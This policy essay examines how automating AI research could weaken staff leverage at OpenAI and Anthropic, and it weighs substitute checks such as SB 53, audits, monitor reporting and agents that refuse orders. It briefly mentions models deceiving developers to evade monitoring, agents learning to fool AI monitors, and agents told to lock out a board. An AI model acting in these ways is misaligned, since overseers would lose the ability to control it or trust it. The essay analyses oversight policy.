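Revenue reduces a developer's dependence on investors. At the end of 2025, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute, so it needed outside money to pay for the rest. By the second quarter of 2026, it earned more than two dollars for every dollar spent on compute, and an investor who refused to put in more money would have had little effect.

Customers could in principle take over the investors' leverage, but Anthropic has 11,900 business customers that each spend more than $100,000 a year. Few could do much damage alone, and they have no easy way to act together.

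Revenue does much less to reduce dependence on compute suppliers. A profitable developer can outbid others for chips, but it can't buy capacity that nobody has built. It also commits to larger compute contracts as it grows. Tully counts $630 billion of these contracts at Anthropic. The company can't cancel about 70% of them, or $441 billion, which is more than six years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If sales grew much more slowly than Anthropic expects, it would have to go back to investors, who could then ask for a great deal in return.

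OpenAI is further from covering its own costs. In February 2026 it told investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute. A July presentation raised the figure to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says 856bn*). OpenAI now expects to use up less cash than it previously forecast, but the total is still $278 billion, most of which will have to come from investors and lenders.

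Companies may also keep their best models to themselves. Stix and colleagues expect some to release less so that competitors can't catch up. A company that did so would give up sales while using more compute for its own research, so it would need investors more.

Automating research shifts a developer's dependence from employees to compute suppliers more reliably than to investors. Compute suppliers have mostly bargained over orders and sales rights, so if they replaced employees as the main source of pressure on a developer's leaders, those leaders would probably hear fewer objections about safety.

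### November 2023 with most of the research automated

Suppose OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman when agents did 95% of the company's research and 50 people directed them. Suppose also that nearly all the staff had threatened to leave and Microsoft had offered to hire them.

| Threat | In November 2023 | With most research automated |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all staff resign | Work on new models stalls | Work slows, but the board may be able to wait |
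| The few people who direct the agents or control access resign | Part of the general walkout | Research may stop within days |
| Microsoft hires the staff | The work continues under Altman | The work continues only if Microsoft can run the models and agents too |
| A supplier cuts off compute | Nobody is known to have threatened it | Research and sales stop together |
| Investors refuse new money | No quick effect | Serious within months for a company that is losing money |

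The board would be in a much stronger position against the staff as a whole. In 2023 about 25 of the 770 employees didn't sign the letter, too few to run OpenAI. With capable agents, 25 people might keep much of the research going while the board hired others. They would need the right skills and passwords, so the outcome could depend on a dozen little-known engineers. If those engineers supported Altman, the board could have legal authority over the company and still be unable to operate its systems.

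Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff would also work differently if most of the research depended on OpenAI's models and agents. The staff could not take those with them, so Microsoft would need machines to run them and the right to use them. If its existing licence covered the research agents, Microsoft could threaten to continue OpenAI's work after hiring only a few of OpenAI's staff.

A threat to cut off compute would frighten the board most. But carrying it out would still hurt Microsoft, and OpenAI could now probably continue some of its research with its other suppliers.

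Investors could put more pressure on a board than they could in 2023. OpenAI now spends far more than it takes in, so a board that had just dismissed a popular chief executive would soon need investors' money. A company with as much cash as Anthropic could ignore its investors for years.

If employees had had less leverage in 2023, their shares would still have given them a reason to want Altman back, but they would have had less power to bring him back. The directors might then have kept their jobs and continued to oversee the company, so the loss of staff leverage would have strengthened the body that was supposed to protect the public.

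The result reverses if the chief executive defies the board. Suppose the directors forbid the release of a dangerous model and he orders it anyway. In 2023 he would have needed many engineers to prepare the release, and they could have stopped it if enough of them refused. With most of the work automated, he might need only the few people who control the AI agents, or nobody if he controlled the agents himself.

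## Could other checks replace staff leverage?

Researchers whom a company can't easily replace are able to refuse dangerous work, inform outsiders about it and bargain for changes in policy. Of the seven possible substitutes below, three would only inform outsiders:

| Proposed check | What it would replace | Who could enforce it | If few people do the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Informing | Courts and attorneys general | Fewer people see anything to report |
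| Incident reports and audits | Informing | Attorneys general | Still works if records are complete |
| Reports on automation | Informing | Nobody yet | More useful than before |
| Government emergency orders | Refusing | Federal officials | Still works |
| AI agents that refuse some orders | Refusing | Whoever controls their training | Still works unless leaders retrain them |
| Staff votes or board seats | Bargaining and refusing | Courts | Depends on who keeps the votes |
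| Conditions in contracts | Bargaining | The investor or supplier | Still works |

### Protection for people who speak up

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has protected some AI whistleblowers. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe in the danger but doesn't have to show that the company broke a law, which addresses one of the complaints in the 2024 "right to warn" letter.

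The threshold for a catastrophic risk is high. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. An employee's fear that a model will give hundreds of patients dangerous medical advice, one at a time, would not meet this definition.

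Covered employees under SB 53 are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, this could mean a few members of a safety team or everyone who works on information security, and a court may have to decide. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility. Any employee can still report that a company has broken SB 53 itself, for example by misleading the public about its safety precautions. Contractors generally have no protection, although companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

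The law also limits whom a covered employee can tell about a catastrophic risk. Permitted recipients include the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate, but not journalists or private evaluators such as METR. The law therefore would not clearly have protected Tomek Korbak, who said OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR.

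An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and legal fees (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025). Once the employee shows that their report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove it would have dismissed them anyway. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, an amount Anthropic earned about every five seconds in the third quarter of 2026. A lawsuit over millions of dollars in lost shares would be a much stronger deterrent.

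Retaliation is still hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company cited unrelated misconduct, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that such cases discourage everyone who still works at the company, because almost nobody can show the real reason for a dismissal.

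SB 53 may do more good inside companies. Large developers have to provide an anonymous reporting channel and update their directors every quarter on what employees have disclosed. Such a channel could have helped OpenAI's board in 2023, when it no longer trusted what the chief executive told it. But anonymous reports are easier to trace when few people do the research, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid a company from looking for the source of a report.

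### Incident reports and audits

SB 53 also makes companies report some incidents, so the state doesn't have to rely on an employee to come forward. A developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority.

SB 53 requires developers to report most incidents only if they have caused death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, which must be reported if it materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it met all the conditions of that exception.

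Large developers also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, including the unreleased models that worry many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. The public can't request the summaries or the incident reports. The office must start publishing annual anonymised reports of incidents by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, whereas a researcher who quits at least deprives the company of some work.

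Illinois went further in July 2026. From 2028, large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the state's AI safety law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety, explain each failure to comply and recommend improvements. The company then has 30 days to send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency and to publish a redacted copy.

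An auditor has no unvested shares to lose by criticising a developer. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may want the job again next year.

The audit will also depend on promises the company wrote itself. If a developer's safety framework commits it to halt training when a model passes a particular hacking test, the auditor can check whether it halted. But the auditor has almost nothing to check if the framework says only that senior leaders will consider the result.

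Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic took in $3 million about every 24 minutes in the third quarter. A listed company would probably worry more about the publicity, and about shareholders suing if an audit contradicted what it had told them.

Audits could work as well for a company with 50 researchers as for one with 1,000, if the agents' records are complete. But they may come late, because frontier companies expect to remove people from research entirely in 2027 or 2028.

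Legislators can also remove audit requirements before they take effect. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that an amendment to SB 53 removed audits that were due to start in 2030. New York dropped a similar requirement after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Illinois kept its audits, although the Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers.

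### The bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without California's threshold of 50 casualties. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back and receive double the lost pay, but the bill was still in committee in June 2026.

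That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so this gave the protections a better chance of a vote. MeriTalk reported that the House had passed its version on 22 July, while the Senate's was stalled. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections. None of these proposals had become law by late August.

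In October three members of the House introduced a bill to protect whistleblowers at any workplace the Federal Trade Commission regulates (Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026).

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that Grassley's original bill could leave unprotected both contracted evaluators and employees who report breaches of state AI law. If a developer with few staff used outside evaluators for most of its human checks, the people best placed to notice a problem might have no protection.

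### Reports on how much the agents do

Existing laws mostly don't require companies to disclose how far they have handed their research to AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues want a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to write a common reporting standard. Companies would report to the government in confidence, in their published safety documents, or both, and independent assessors would check the reports. The proposed measures include:

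- the share of deliberately planted flaws that both AI monitors and people miss;
- how long people take to review and fix a problem after a monitor flags it;
- how autonomously agents do each kind of research task, with a warning for any line of research in which they lead every task;
- how much compute agents can spend on experiments without asking anyone;
- which decisions the company reserves for people, and how often those people reject flawed proposals planted among the agents' recommendations.

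American airport security already uses tests like these, projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. An invented example shows why companies should report the results for people and AI monitors separately:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws planted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Caught by AI monitors | 950 | 980 |
| Caught by people among the rest | 10 of 50 | 1 of 20 |
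| Missed by both | 4% | 1.9% |

The overall result improves, but people now catch only 5% of what the monitors miss, down from 20%. If agents learned to fool the monitors, people would catch very little.

These reports would become more useful as staff numbers fell. Researchers could also use them to see how much leverage they still had, because a list of reserved decisions shows who can still say no. But companies don't have to take part, and voluntary access has limits. For example, METR's assessment of Anthropic went ahead without a planned check on how much compute the company devoted to safety.

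Someone also has to be able to act on the reports. Pistillo and colleagues cite two bills: the FRONTIER Act, which would give emergency powers to the commerce secretary, and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give them to the homeland security secretary. Either official could then stop work that researchers could once stop by refusing to do it. But an administration whose president calls talk of a slowdown a hoax might never use these powers.

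### AI agents that refuse

A leader who no longer needs human staff might still need AI agents willing to obey. In the Forethought report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers set rules requiring their AI systems to follow the law. Agents that do AI research would also refuse to help anyone bypass security or give a future model a hidden loyalty to a particular person. Independent groups would test whether models followed the rules, and auditors would search the models, training data and training code for hidden loyalties.

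A chief executive could respond to a refusal by retraining the agents, which might be much quicker than replacing a team of engineers. The rules therefore protect the public only if the chief executive can't change them alone. Davidson and his co-authors want security that holds even against senior executives. They concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose, but argue that nobody inside a company can switch off government oversight.

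The rules would also have to settle whom the agents obey in a dispute. Suppose a board dismisses a chief executive and he tells the agents to lock the directors out. Agents trained to follow "the company" could side with either. A rule that the board's lawful decisions come first would help directors keep control, but it wouldn't protect the public from a reckless board.

Forethought's other main safeguard is to share the strongest capabilities with several independent groups. If only the chief executive's team can use the best model, nobody else may be able to understand the code it writes. A safety team, a board committee and an outside auditor with access to the same model could each use it to look for hidden changes. This takes few people, so it suits a highly automated company, but it gives more people the chance to leak or misuse the model.

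### Winning commitments that last

Researchers could use the leverage they have now to secure some of these checks. The Brookings essay urges them to organise and press for an elected representative on the board, or for a works council, a formal staff body that advises management. Its author expects researchers' power to grow. If automation reduces that power instead, they have more reason to act soon, but any promise they win now may not last.

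In the earlier example, losing its research team would cost a company 15 today, but only 2.5 once agents could cover more of the work. To keep the team today, the company would accept a safety policy that costs it 10. After automation, it could drop the policy, let the team leave and be 7.5 better off. The policy would then survive only if a court, regulator or contract partner could add at least 7.5 to the cost of breaking it.

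The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used similar reasoning to explain why European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century. An elite facing revolution could promise to share its wealth, but people had no reason to trust that it would keep the promise once the danger had passed. Giving people the vote made the promise more believable because voting rights were harder to take back.

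Some employees already have such votes. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees in the country, staff fill half the seats on the supervisory board, but shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties. At Volkswagen, building or moving a factory requires approval from two-thirds of the board, so employee representatives can block it. They also held half the seats while Volkswagen was cheating on diesel emissions tests, so board seats for staff don't ensure that anyone protects the public. American law gives staff less power over company decisions. A union could make OpenAI bargain over pay and working conditions, but generally not over which models it releases.

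Anthropic's employees also have a few limited votes, which could help the founders overrule the company's trust.

Contracts could supply the outside penalty. SoftBank made $20 billion of its investment in OpenAI depend on a change in the company's legal form, and an investor could make a similar sum depend on a clean safety audit. A cloud company could reserve the right to withhold new capacity from a developer that broke its own safety framework. That threat would be more believable than a threat to switch off machines already in use, because it would cost the supplier less. However, investors and suppliers can waive their own conditions, and they usually profit when a developer grows. A supplier that also competes with the developer, such as SpaceX, might enforce a safety clause mainly to hurt a competitor.

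In 2025, OpenAI accepted conditions from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. These conditions are already in force, and they avoid much of this problem because neither official profits from OpenAI's growth and voters can replace both. But the officials secured them through their legal powers, not through pressure from OpenAI's staff.

### Who should hold a veto?

The public doesn't elect AI researchers, and many of them own shares worth millions. If OpenAI's staff had held a board seat in November 2023, their representative would almost certainly have wanted Sam Altman back. The directors probably couldn't have dismissed him if they had needed the staff's consent.

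A narrower right would be harder to use in a chief executive's defence. For example, a tenth of the research staff could be allowed to delay a release for 30 days while an independent assessor examined the model, but have no vote on who runs the company. A minority worried about the model could then act without persuading hundreds of colleagues to resign, and employees worried about their shares could not block a product permanently.

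But in a company with only 20 researchers, a tenth is two people, and managers would have chosen everyone who was left. Before the staff became that small, the right to demand a delay would have to pass to someone management doesn't control, such as an auditor the company can't dismiss.
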